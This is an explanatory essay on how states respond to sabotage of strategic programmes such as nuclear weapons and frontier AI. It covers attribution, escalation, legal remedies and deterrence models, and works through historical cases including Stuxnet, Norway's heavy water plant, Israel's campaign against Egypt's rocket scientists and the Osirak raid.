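# How States Respond to Sabotage of Strategic Technology Programmes

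## What is sabotage of a strategic technology programme, and how can a state answer it?

Sabotage of a strategic technology programme is deliberate damage by one state to the equipment, software, staff or supplies of another state's programme, short of an openly declared military attack. A programme is "strategic" when its success would change the balance of power. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles are the usual examples, and frontier AI (the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day) is a newer one. Allied saboteurs attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War. In the 1970s, Israel reportedly planted explosives on a reactor core in a French port before it could be shipped to Iraq. The best-known later case is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at the centrifuges in Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant.

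Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, survey these cases and many others in war, in peace and in between. They end with questions for later research, including how the victims of sabotage reacted and whether it led to escalation.

### What counts as sabotage

International law does not define sabotage, as the Lieber Institute's *Sabotage in Law* points out. The nearest thing to a definition is in a 2025 Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Intelligence Wars*. The commentary describes saboteurs as acting clandestinely or under false pretences behind enemy lines to destroy or damage the enemy's objects and materiel. This description suits a wartime raid but is a poor fit for a peacetime attack through a supplier's software or for the killing of a scientist, either of which can set a programme back.

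Rovner and colleagues define sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction is the ordinary trouble of any large organisation, such as failing parts and distrust between colleagues. A saboteur makes it worse until the work slows. The harm can outlast the broken machine because staff start hunting for a culprit and engineers stop trusting their instruments. This definition is broad enough to include a clerk who misfiles papers on purpose, and it leaves open whether the attacker admits the act. A narrower definition, secret or unacknowledged damage to a programme, is easier to use when studying how states respond.

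The same authors doubt that sabotage alone can stop a committed nuclear programme, because the targeted state replaces faulty parts, finds other suppliers and keeps what its scientists have learned. That state usually still has a programme afterwards and has to decide what to do with it.

Sabotage differs from espionage, sanctions and open military strikes. Espionage takes information and leaves the system running. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) describes one example, Flame, malware that investigators found in 2012 on the computers of senior Iranian officials. It copied files and keystrokes but did no material damage. Sanctions apply public pressure from outside, as when the UN Security Council imposed them on Iran for not suspending enrichment. An open strike uses acknowledged military force, as when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor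 in 1981. Real operations mix these activities. Spying usually comes first because a saboteur needs to know where a system is weak, but spies tend to dislike the sabotage that follows because the damage reveals their access.

### Who did it, and who admits it

Attribution means finding out who carried out an attack, and with how much confidence. Deniability is the attacker's ability to avoid official responsibility, even when many people suspect the truth. Rovner and colleagues distinguish clandestine operations, which the victim does not notice, from covert ones, in which the victim may see the damage but cannot establish who caused it. Sabotage typically begins as clandestine and becomes covert, because the intrusion has to stay hidden but its results do not have to.

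It can be hard to tell even whether an attack took place, because complex machinery also breaks by itself and leaders sometimes prefer blaming a foreign enemy to admitting poor maintenance. After a train derailed in India in 2016 and killed 151 people, the railway minister alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan. Forensic reports then ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track.

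Some attackers want the victim to know who was responsible. In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded, and the following February Israel's prime minister presented the US president with a golden pager. Scholars use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the attacker shows what it can do without formally admitting responsibility. The victim may also have reasons to keep up the pretence. By staying silent, it can gain time to rebuild its defences without alerting the saboteur, study the saboteur's methods, and avoid public demands for a response that the government would rather not make.

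Proxies, meaning groups outside a state's own forces that act with its support or direction, make attribution even harder. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia describes a spectrum of state involvement, from intelligence officers carrying out sabotage themselves to governments knowingly ignoring criminals. Russia's online recruitment of local "gig workers" for sabotage in Europe falls between these extremes. Even if an arsonist is caught and imprisoned, the link to a government may still only be inferred.

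### Escalation, upwards and outwards

The standard definition of escalation, from RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on perception, a reply that the victim of sabotage regards as merely equal may look to the other side like a new kind of war. A campaign can also escalate by steps too small to notice. RAND cites the American submarine war on Japanese shipping, which grew from near insignificance to the ruin of Japan's economy, though no single action changed the terms of the conflict. A long run of small sabotage operations could plausibly escalate in the same way.

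Strategists distinguish between vertical and horizontal escalation. In *Horizontal Escalation*, Fitzsimmons (2019) describes vertical escalation as intensifying a conflict, by using more force or new types of weapon or target, and horizontal escalation as expanding it geographically. HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, uses "horizontal" more broadly, to include moving the conflict to another time or domain as well as another place. The broader usage is more helpful for sabotage, because a state may respond to the wrecking of a laboratory by attacking a bank's computers. Firing missiles at the attacker's air bases would be vertical escalation. Bombing the area outside its embassy in a third country would be horizontal, though it would also raise the level of violence if the original sabotage had killed nobody.

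Asymmetric retaliation uses different means or targets from the original attack. Often the victim has little choice but to reply this way, since a state whose only enrichment plant has just lost its centrifuges may have no way into its rival's nuclear sites. Fitzsimmons, borrowing from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, describes it as moving one's reaction onto "terrain better suited" to one's own strengths. States commonly use cyber weapons and proxy forces for such replies. An asymmetric reply need not be an escalation. A state that answers an explosion by defacing websites, for example, has responded with less violence.

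### The possible replies

The ratings below are rough judgements about the typical case, since nobody has measured these properties across a set of incidents. "Cost" covers money, effort and the risk of provoking something worse.

| Reply | How visible | How costly to the victim | How deniable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Invisible unless the damage leaks | Cheap at first, but the attacker may try again | Fully, provided the loss itself stays secret |
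| Repair and hardening | Low; suppliers or inspectors may notice new equipment | Moderate: money, delay, slower work under tighter security | Rarely an issue, since defence at home is lawful |
| Acceleration of the programme | High if the state announces it or inspectors have access | High: resources, plus the danger of sanctions or a strike | The work is hard to deny; the motive is easy to deny |
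| Concealment of the programme | Low by design, very high on exposure | High: duplicate or buried sites, and a diplomatic price if found | High until exposure |
| Cyber attack | Anything from a hidden intrusion to public disruption | Low to moderate, with some risk of a counter-attack | High officially, weaker as forensic evidence builds up |
| Proxy attack | High, though the sponsor stays in the background | Moderate: arms, money and imperfect control of the proxy | Moderate; a known patron will draw suspicion |
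| Military strike | Very high | Very high, including the risk of war | Almost none |
| Legal or economic measures | High, because publicity is part of the purpose | Low to moderate: lost trade, and disclosure of the damage | None |

A government can combine several of these responses. It can stay silent in public, rebuild the damaged hall, and order a hack of the suspected attacker in the same month. Repair also has a less visible drawback that the table understates. Rovner and colleagues observe that the search for an explanation may cause paranoia and internal recrimination, in which case the victim's own security service adds to the friction the saboteur wanted to create.

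### What the law lets a victim do

A victim that wants legal cover for its reply has three categories to choose from.

The mildest response is retorsion, the legal term for conduct that is unfriendly but lawful. *Countermeasures*, the UN International Law Commission's commentary on the rules of state responsibility, lists limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. Another example is Poland's closure of the Russian consulate in Krakow in May 2025, after it found evidence that Russian intelligence was behind a fire that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre. Retorsion doesn't require proof that would satisfy a court, because the state could lawfully do the same without any provocation.

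A countermeasure is an act, such as freezing another state's assets, that would normally break an obligation but is lawful because the other state broke an obligation first. It must target the responsible state, be proportionate to the injury, avoid force, and be reversible as far as possible. It must aim to make the responsible state stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. The victim must first demand compliance and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission warns that a state that misjudges the facts acts at its own risk and may itself become the wrongdoer.

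Self-defence is the only one of the three that permits force. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows it if an "armed attack" occurs, and the International Court of Justice uses an attack's scale and effects to judge whether it reaches that level.

These rules are hard to apply to covert sabotage. A formal demand means naming a culprit and disclosing the damage, which a victim may wish to avoid for the reasons already given. The culprit will probably deny responsibility, and the sabotage may have ended before anyone understands what happened, leaving only a loss to repair. A victim that prefers to answer in secret also faces the requirement to give notice. Roscini calls a duty to announce cyber countermeasures probably unrealistic, because an announcement removes their anonymity and lets the target strengthen its defences, though he adds that the notice need not give the content or timing of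 the measure.

Roscini, writing on the law as of November 2013, argues that if Stuxnet did break centrifuges, it was a use of force, but arguably too small to be an armed attack. On that reading, a state can suffer unlawful force and have no right to use force in return, because self-defence requires an armed attack and countermeasures exclude force. Building a nuclear weapon is not in itself an armed attack either, so in his view a saboteur cannot plead self-defence merely because a rival is trying to get one.

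### Why the record is hard to read

A selection effect distorts any count of how often sabotage leads to retaliation, because the visible cases differ from the invisible ones. A victim does not reply to sabotage that it never discovers or mistakes for bad workmanship. Some replies are secret, so outsiders do not count them.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading a published retaliation rate can be. Suppose states carry out 100 acts of sabotage and the victims notice 40. They retaliate openly for 10, secretly for 10, and not at all for 20. Outside researchers hear of 25 of the 40: all 10 with open replies, 5 with secret replies that look like inaction, and 10 with no reply. They will report a retaliation rate of 40% (10 out of 25). Victims actually retaliated for 20% of all acts, so the reported rate overstates the risk to a state considering a secret operation. But they retaliated for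 50% of the acts they noticed, so it understates how often governments respond once they discover sabotage. Researchers cannot correct the rate without knowing how many acts and replies stayed hidden.

Attackers also choose their victims and methods based on the response they expect. De Buchet writes in *Hybrid Threats and the Evolution of Russian Sabotage* that Moscow historically favoured attacks that it could plausibly deny and that were unlikely to draw serious retaliation. Its recent operations in Europe appear to follow the same logic, staying below the threshold for NATO's collective defence. If that is typical, a history of mild responses is little evidence of how a state would respond to a bolder attack, because attacking governments decided against bolder attacks.

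Silence also causes problems because its legal meaning is open to dispute. The legal scholar David Fidler read the muted international reaction to Stuxnet as a sign that states did not think it broke the rules on the use of force. Roscini disagrees because no government had admitted the operation or offered a legal defence that others could accept. Other governments may have stayed quiet because they lacked reliable information, welcomed the delay to Iran's programme, or wanted to keep the same option for themselves.

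The last difficulty is establishing motive. Governments rarely publish the order for a reprisal, so researchers infer the reason for an attack from its date, which is weak evidence between hostile states. Suppose a state attacks its rival at random, four times a year on average, for reasons unrelated to sabotage. The chance of at least one attack in the six months after any given explosion is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. A researcher who treats every attack in that window as revenge will therefore find revenge after most explosions, even though sabotage influenced none of the attacks.

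A shorter window reduces the coincidences (to about 63% at three months) but misses real reprisals when a state waits a year for an opportunity. It can also still include unrelated attacks. Cyber and proxy operations can take months to prepare, so an attack two weeks after an explosion may have been under way before it. Better evidence would be an intercepted order, testimony from a participant, or a rise in attacks well above the earlier rate. A public claim of revenge is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government under pressure at home has reason to present an operation it had already planned as retaliation.

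## Why would a victim retaliate, and why might it hold back?

Retaliation does not undo the damage from sabotage, so a government that hits back must expect some other benefit. It has to weigh that benefit against the risk of hitting the wrong state or starting a fight it cannot win. Three bodies of theory bear on this choice: work on doubt about the culprit, on secrecy as a way of keeping conflicts small, and on limited attacks as a substitute for preventive war, meaning a war begun to stop a rival from growing stronger. Only the work on doubt directly models a victim deciding whether to retaliate, so applying the other two requires some extrapolation.

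### What a victim can gain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) lists several possible benefits of retaliation. Retaliating can disrupt an attack that is still under way, give the victim a reputation that discourages the next attack, and satisfy a psychological or political wish for vengeance. Reputation probably matters most to a state whose programme will take many more years, because the saboteur has plenty of time to attack again.

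Leaders also have their own position to protect. The political scientist Austin Carson, replying to reviews of his book in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), writes that once a war starts, leaders of democracies and autocracies alike often fear pressure from elites or the public to retaliate. Sabotage in peacetime could create similar pressure, but only if people at home learn about it.

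A victim may also retaliate to regain bargaining power. Other governments may offer concessions to stop a state from finishing an enrichment plant, but sabotaging the plant reduces what they will offer. If the victim responds by hacking the attacker's banks or arming its enemies, it can offer to stop in exchange for concessions.

### What holds it back

Some victims are too weak or too preoccupied to retaliate. RANE's *As It Awaits Iran's Retaliation, Israel Mulls More Preemptive Strikes* (2024) observes that Israel has often struck the nuclear programmes of countries poorly placed to retaliate on a large scale. Iraq, for example, was at war with Iran when Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor. Stronger victims can also hold back if they have more to lose. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because it has no vulnerable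 technology sector for an opponent to disrupt.

A mistaken reprisal can also create a new enemy. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military computer networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusion to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

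Finally, the victim may want to hide the damage, which a public reprisal would confirm. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) describes a related fear of disclosure in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein had reason to turn away weapons inspectors because they would have recorded the extent and location of his weapons, and his enemies could have used that information.

### How sure does the victim need to be?

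An invented example shows how much doubt about the culprit a victim can tolerate and still retaliate. An explosion wrecks part of a country's enrichment plant. The government values punishing the guilty state at 10 and counts punishing an innocent one as a loss of 15. Carrying out the operation is a further loss of 2, whether or not the target is guilty. If p is the government's confidence that state A was responsible, the expected value of striking A is 10p − 15(1 − p) − 2 = 25p − 17. This is positive only if the government is more than 68% confident that A was responsible.

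Before the investigation, the government puts the probability of an accident at 0.5, of an attack by state A at 0.3 and of an attack by state B at 0.2. Investigators then find suspicious code in the plant's control system and estimate how likely this discovery would be under each explanation. The revised probability of each explanation is its starting probability multiplied by that likelihood, divided by the sum of the three products (0.33).

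| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Revised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| State A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| State B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

At 0.73 confidence in A's guilt, the government retaliates, despite a 27% chance of punishing the wrong party. If the probability of seeing this evidence if A were guilty was 0.5 instead of 0.8, that confidence would reach only 0.63 and the government would hold back. A is the leading suspect by a wide margin in both cases. A real government would struggle to tell 0.63 from 0.73, yet that difference determines whether it retaliates.

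The other motives change the threshold. If public anger raises the value of punishing the guilty state from 10 to 15, the threshold drops to 0.57 and the weaker evidence is enough to justify retaliation. If A might answer with missiles, raising the downside of acting from 2 to 5, the threshold rises to 0.80 and the government holds back even on the stronger evidence. An outsider who sees no reprisal therefore can't tell whether the victim doubted who was responsible or feared the response.

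### When several rivals could be guilty

Baliga and colleagues model this kind of decision as a game with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker has an opportunity to strike at a time. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it knows about the event, such as which systems failed and where the code seems to come from. It may perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. Stuxnet is their example of a missed attack, because for a long time the Iranians blamed the broken centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people.

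The defender is assumed to want to punish the culprit if it knows who that is, though it would rather not have been attacked at all. It retaliates when the benefit of retaliation is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent, with the benefit measured on a scale where punishing an innocent state is a loss of 1. The 0.68 threshold above is the same rule in different units.

Their central result is that one aggressive attacker makes it easier for all the others to attack. Suppose that in the invented example B starts attacking twice as often, while A's behaviour and the plant's accident rate stay the same. The starting odds of accident, A and B change from 5:3:2 to 5:3:4. The same strong evidence against A now gives the government only 0.65 confidence that A was responsible, so it holds back. B's extra attacks therefore let A attack more freely. Baliga and colleagues conclude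 that a defender cannot deter its rivals one at a time, although American strategy documents tend to assume it can when they concentrate on Russia and China.

Attackers can exploit this. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect after its hack of Sony Pictures. In the model, a state is more attractive to impersonate if it is aggressive and if its own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

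Better detection can make things worse for the defender. In one hypothetical example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. A signal pointing to Israel gives Iran 76% confidence and a signal pointing to Saudi Arabia gives it certainty, so it retaliates after either. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust the Saudi signal enough to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some of those extra attacks appear to come from Israel, which lowers Iran's confidence in the Israeli signal to 67%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Both rivals then attack at every opportunity.

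Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model. In the invented example, halving the plant's accident rate would raise the victim's confidence that A was responsible from 0.63 to 0.70 on the weaker evidence, enough to justify retaliation. Better maintenance would therefore both prevent accidents and help deter sabotage, because a saboteur could no longer count on the victim blaming its own engineers.

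In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a more destructive means of retaliation always improves deterrence, although they acknowledge that the model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. Adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because attackers know that a defender unsure who attacked will choose it over the harsher one. A victim that acquires the tools for a mild cyber reply may therefore become less able to deter attacks.

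Defenders do better if they can commit to a policy in advance, for instance by publishing a doctrine. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. Holding back makes sense because, as a firm policy deters more attacks, a larger share of the remaining ambiguous signals will be false alarms. In one example from the 2020 paper, a defender commits to retaliating three times out of four after the clearest signal and never after a less clear one. The attacker, which previously attacked at every opportunity, now attacks at one in four.

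This theory implies that retaliation should become more likely as the victim grows surer of the culprit, and less likely when another plausible suspect becomes more active. If governments regularly did nothing even when they knew who had attacked them, that would be evidence against doubt as the main cause of restraint. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says that Titan Rain, the theft of American military data in the early 2000s, went unanswered because of uncertainty about the thief. This supports the theory only weakly in cases of sabotage, because Washington might have let a theft of data pass even if it had been certain who was responsible.

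The main objection to the model by Baliga and colleagues is that it leaves out what happens after the first reply. They deliberately set aside the old question of whether a threat to retaliate is credible, so their defender never holds back out of fear of the culprit. Attackers and defenders also have fixed roles, so a state hit in retaliation cannot strike back. Baliga and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest that confusion might even limit the spread of a conflict, since a state struck by mistake may not know whom to hit in return.

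### Secrecy that both sides protect

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953, and Soviet records credit them with downing 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon detected them, but the US government helped keep the secret, so its silence cannot be explained by uncertainty about who was responsible. According to Lawfare's review of Carson's book, the secrecy lasted until intelligence documents were declassified about half a century later.

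In *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of outside powers that covertly join other countries' wars, Carson argues that rivals keep quiet about each other's involvement in a shared effort to avoid a larger war. He assumes that the major powers all want to avoid large-scale escalation but cannot be sure of controlling it. Once the public knows that a rival is killing the country's pilots, hawks will demand revenge, and each side may also misread how far the other intends to go.

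Secrecy reduces both dangers. Without official confirmation, hawks on either side have less to rally around. An intervening state also signals restraint by accepting the limits of fighting in secret. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, another review of the book, explains that a rival does the same when it detects the intervention but declines to exploit it for propaganda. The pretence can survive even after journalists expose the operation, because refusing to admit it still signals restraint.

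John Schuessler, a reviewer in the Goddard roundtable, reports that Carson's explanation fits both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. The cases come from the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and Carson draws heavily on archives. That is a good fit, but none of those wars grew into a general war between the great powers, so they are limited evidence of how often secrecy fails to contain a conflict.

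Carson's cases are also all wars. Applying his argument to peacetime sabotage is a natural extension, since a victim of sabotage can also stay silent to avoid public demands for a reply. Carson himself goes beyond his cases, applying the idea to confrontations between the United States and Iran around 2019 and 2020. He thinks covert reactions there suggested a wish to calm things down, while open ones risked a wider conflict.

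If Carson is right, a government that privately identifies its attacker would often keep quiet or answer in secret. Public exposure would increase the pressure for a violent reply, and an open boast by the attacker would increase it further. Evidence that unacknowledged attacks draw replies at least as violent as acknowledged attacks that did similar damage would contradict this. Experiments on cyber escalation test a related idea. Single cases are harder to use against the theory, because Carson says it is not a "master cause" of all secrecy in war and can attribute a silence that doesn't fit to embarrassment or the protection of intelligence sources.

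Schuessler himself finds it odd that hawks have so much influence and that rivals struggle to communicate if every major power dreads a large war as much as Carson assumes. He suspects that the wars stayed secret because the outside powers could accept losing them, and he doubts that the theory would hold in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where more would be at stake. The same doubt applies to sabotage, because a government that sees its nuclear programme as the guarantee of its survival might not put avoiding conflict ahead of protecting the programme.

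Jessica Weeks, another reviewer, adds that a leader who responds only in secret may look weak at home. Carson agrees that this is a drawback, but points out that a government can pair a covert operation with a milder public one, or brief legislators in private, to show that it is responding.

### Limited attacks in place of war

Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, argues that limited, destructive operations, which he calls "hassling", can avert a preventive war, although many academics regard them as destabilising. A state that is building nuclear weapons cannot convincingly promise not to use its future strength to demand more, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has the advantage. Hassling reduces the state's growth in power enough to make bargaining possible. Schram's examples include Stuxnet and Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, so the term covers some open strikes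 as well as sabotage.

In the 2020 paper's model, the victim of sabotage is a rising state that decides how much to invest in its programme. Its rival can go to war at once, or damage the programme and then offer a settlement. The offer just matches what the rising state could expect from fighting with whatever remains of the programme. The rising state accepts because war would bring it nothing more. Sabotage therefore weakens its bargaining position without giving it a reason to start a war.

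In the strongest challenge to the comforting version of this theory, Schram himself argues that a state that knows its rival is good at sabotage may expect sabotage instead of invasion, and so take bigger risks. He measures the size of a programme by how much it would add to its owner's chance of winning a later war. In his model, the largest programme that a rival will tolerate without going to war equals the two sides' combined costs of war plus a quarter of the rival's ability to hassle, his term for using limited attacks such as sabotage.

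An invented example shows how better sabotage can lead to a more ambitious programme and a higher risk of war. The two states would together lose 0.2 in a war. The rising state thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is a skilled saboteur, with an ability of 0.3, and a 20% chance that it is a poor one, with an ability of 0.2. It chooses a programme of 0.25, which even the poor saboteur would tolerate, so there is no war. The rival then visibly improves, so that its ability is 0.5 if it is skilled and 0.3 if it is poor. The rising state now does better to gamble on a programme of 0.325. The skilled saboteur would tolerate this, but there is a 20% chance that the rival is the poor one and would go to war. The skilled saboteur would also destroy more of the programme than before.

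Schram thinks something like this may have happened in Iraq. In 1998 the United States responded to Iraq's obstruction of inspectors with Operation Desert Fox, four days of bombing against weapons facilities. Saddam may have concluded that further defiance would probably bring more strikes like these, but in 2003 it brought an invasion. Confirming this would take evidence of what Saddam expected. The opposite can also happen, since a rival able to wreck any programme with almost no effort might discourage other states from starting one.

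Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that minor, inconclusive operations help states avoid preventive war because the operations are costly. Schram instead argues that hassling keeps the peace by damaging the programme. If costly operations prevent wars even when they don't delay the programme, Liu has the better explanation. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, go further and argue that limited conflict can help potential adversaries build trust.

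Schram's account would be hard to defend if states that could slow a rival's programme by limited means went to war as often as states that could not. Testing this is difficult because governments may turn to sabotage in the disputes that were already the most dangerous. The 2020 model is also limited as a guide to retaliation, because after the attack the victim can only accept a settlement or go to war. It cannot hack the attacker, use a proxy or kill an official, which are the replies a government would be most likely to consider if it wanted to avoid both surrender and war.

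### Telling the explanations apart

A victim that stays silent after an explosion may not know who did it, may know and want to keep the conflict small, or may have decided that a settlement is better than a war. Silence fits all three explanations, so moments when one condition changes and the others stay the same are more useful to study.

If a newspaper names a culprit that the victim's government had already identified in secret, Carson would expect more pressure to retaliate because the public now knows. The government is no surer than before, so greater certainty cannot explain a sudden reprisal. If new intelligence reaches only the government, Baliga and colleagues would expect retaliation to become more likely, and Carson would expect any retaliation to stay hidden. Schram's argument can be tested by comparing sabotage that sets a programme back with sabotage that fails, because only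 a real delay should make the saboteur less inclined to go to war.

Tests like these depend on knowing when a government became confident about who had attacked it, and how confident it was. In the Korean case, outsiders waited about fifty years for the documents. For most sabotage since 2000, they have only public reactions, which a government may have designed to hide what it knew.

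## What did states do after attacks on their weapons programmes before 2010?

Attacks from before 2010 are rare, but they are easier to study than recent ones because some archives have opened and some of the people involved have talked. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. They wanted to learn why states attack other states' nuclear programmes and whether the attacks delay a bomb. They did not study how the attacked states responded, so evidence about that has to come from the individual cases.

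### Who attacks nuclear programmes, and when

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It counts an attack if a government approved it, it used force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, and it was meant to delay the development of a bomb. The data therefore include wartime bombing but exclude the murder of scientists and attacks on missile projects. Fuhrmann and Kreps's companion study of whether such attacks worked covers 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007.

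Most attacks happened during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. They evidently treat American missile attacks on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict. Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, uses a broader definition that includes sabotage, killings and cyber attacks, and finds 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023. Observers attribute many of them to Israel.

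Abandoned plans are useful data because completed attacks alone can't show what stops a state from attacking. Fuhrmann describes several in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. President Kennedy's advisers considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear plants. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1967 crisis. In the 1980s, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute.

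An attack is more likely when the two states have a history of violent conflict and when the target has an authoritarian government. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India had also considered or built a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. For the same reason, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied. Israel did attack Iran in June 2025, but that reason no longer applied, because the two countries had fired on each other directly in 2024.

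Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2009 paper also challenges the idea that fear of retaliation protects nuclear programmes. It finds that states will accept substantial consequences if they believe a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. If so, the selection effect in the record of how states responded to attacks is smaller than it might otherwise be.

Some of the abandoned plans are exceptions to this pattern. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India feared international condemnation if it attacked Kahuta. A few exceptions don't disprove a general pattern, but China and North Korea were among the targets best able to retaliate, so some selection effect remains.

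In the companion study, peacetime attacks slowed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi facilities escaped attack because the United States did not know they existed. The successful attacks came when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is also when they had the weakest legal justification.

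### Norway, 1942 to 1944

German scientists needed heavy water for their reactor experiments, and their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, and German forces executed the survivors. Norwegian operatives with Allied support later sabotaged it. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the site, which delayed production by a few months.

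Germany repaired the plant and then abandoned the site. In 1944 it tried to ship heavy water and equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry on Lake Tinnsjø. The move had taken the material from a guarded factory to a boat that a small team could sink.

Germany and Britain were already bombing each other's cities, so a separate reprisal for the attacks on heavy water production would have been hard to distinguish from the rest of the war. The case is a useful example of repair and relocation under repeated attack, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a state at peace would respond with force.

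### The rocket scientists in Egypt, 1962 to 1963

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets that German engineers had helped design. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began a campaign against the engineers and their suppliers. In September Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that bought parts for the project, disappeared. In November a letter bomb badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, a leading designer, and a parcel bomb killed five people at a rocket factory near Cairo. The following March, Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and an associate for threatening the daughter of another scientist, and the campaign became a public scandal.

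Egypt tightened security around the Germans and continued its rocket programme. It is not known to have attacked Israel in return. President Nasser threatened several times in the 1960s to attack Israel's nuclear facilities, but Horschig considers these empty threats meant to make the United States act against the Israeli nuclear programme. Because the threats were about that programme, they are poor evidence that Egypt was responding to the letter bombs.

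Egypt's reasons for restraint can only be inferred. It had been sending troops to the civil war in Yemen since the autumn of 1962 and probably did not want a second front. Many of the victims were also foreigners in Europe, so their injuries put less pressure on Nasser than a raid on an Egyptian city would have. The scandal threatened Israel's relations with West Germany, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion clashed with the Mossad's head, Isser Harel, who resigned. The rocket project faded over the next few years as West Germany drew the scientists home with other jobs and the rockets still lacked a reliable guidance system.

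### Osirak: an open attack without an armed reply

Iraq continued with its Osirak reactor after Israel tried sabotage and assassination, and Israel then bombed it. After the explosion at the reactor's core in France, callers to the police claimed responsibility on behalf of a terrorist group that was never heard of again, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Rodger Claire's history of the operation. Claire says Israel also killed three Iraqi nuclear scientists in Western Europe. The false claim may have helped Israel by giving Iraq another suspect, although little public evidence shows whom Iraq blamed.

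Iran was the first state to bomb the Osirak reactor itself. Days after Saddam Hussein invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, Iranian aircraft returning from another raid hit the reactor and caused minor damage. From March 1984 Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr, Iran's unfinished nuclear power station. These attacks may not have been revenge for Osirak, since they began three and a half years later and Fuhrmann places them within a wider Iraqi campaign against economic and industrial targets. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, Iran backed a resolution against such strikes, but Iraq ignored it.

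On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Within days, Prime Minister Menachem Begin publicly defended the raid and declared that Israel would allow no enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Iraq therefore knew who was responsible. Under Carson's theory of secrecy, Begin's public statement should also have made it harder for Saddam to do nothing.

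Iraq did not strike back after Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. It was nine months into a war with Iran and could not easily reach Israel. Fuhrmann reports that Libya wanted to avenge the raid by attacking Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, but neither showed much interest. Iraq's lack of interest, even with a willing partner, suggests that it did not want the fight. It instead took its case to the UN Security Council, which condemned the raid and declared Iraq entitled to redress.

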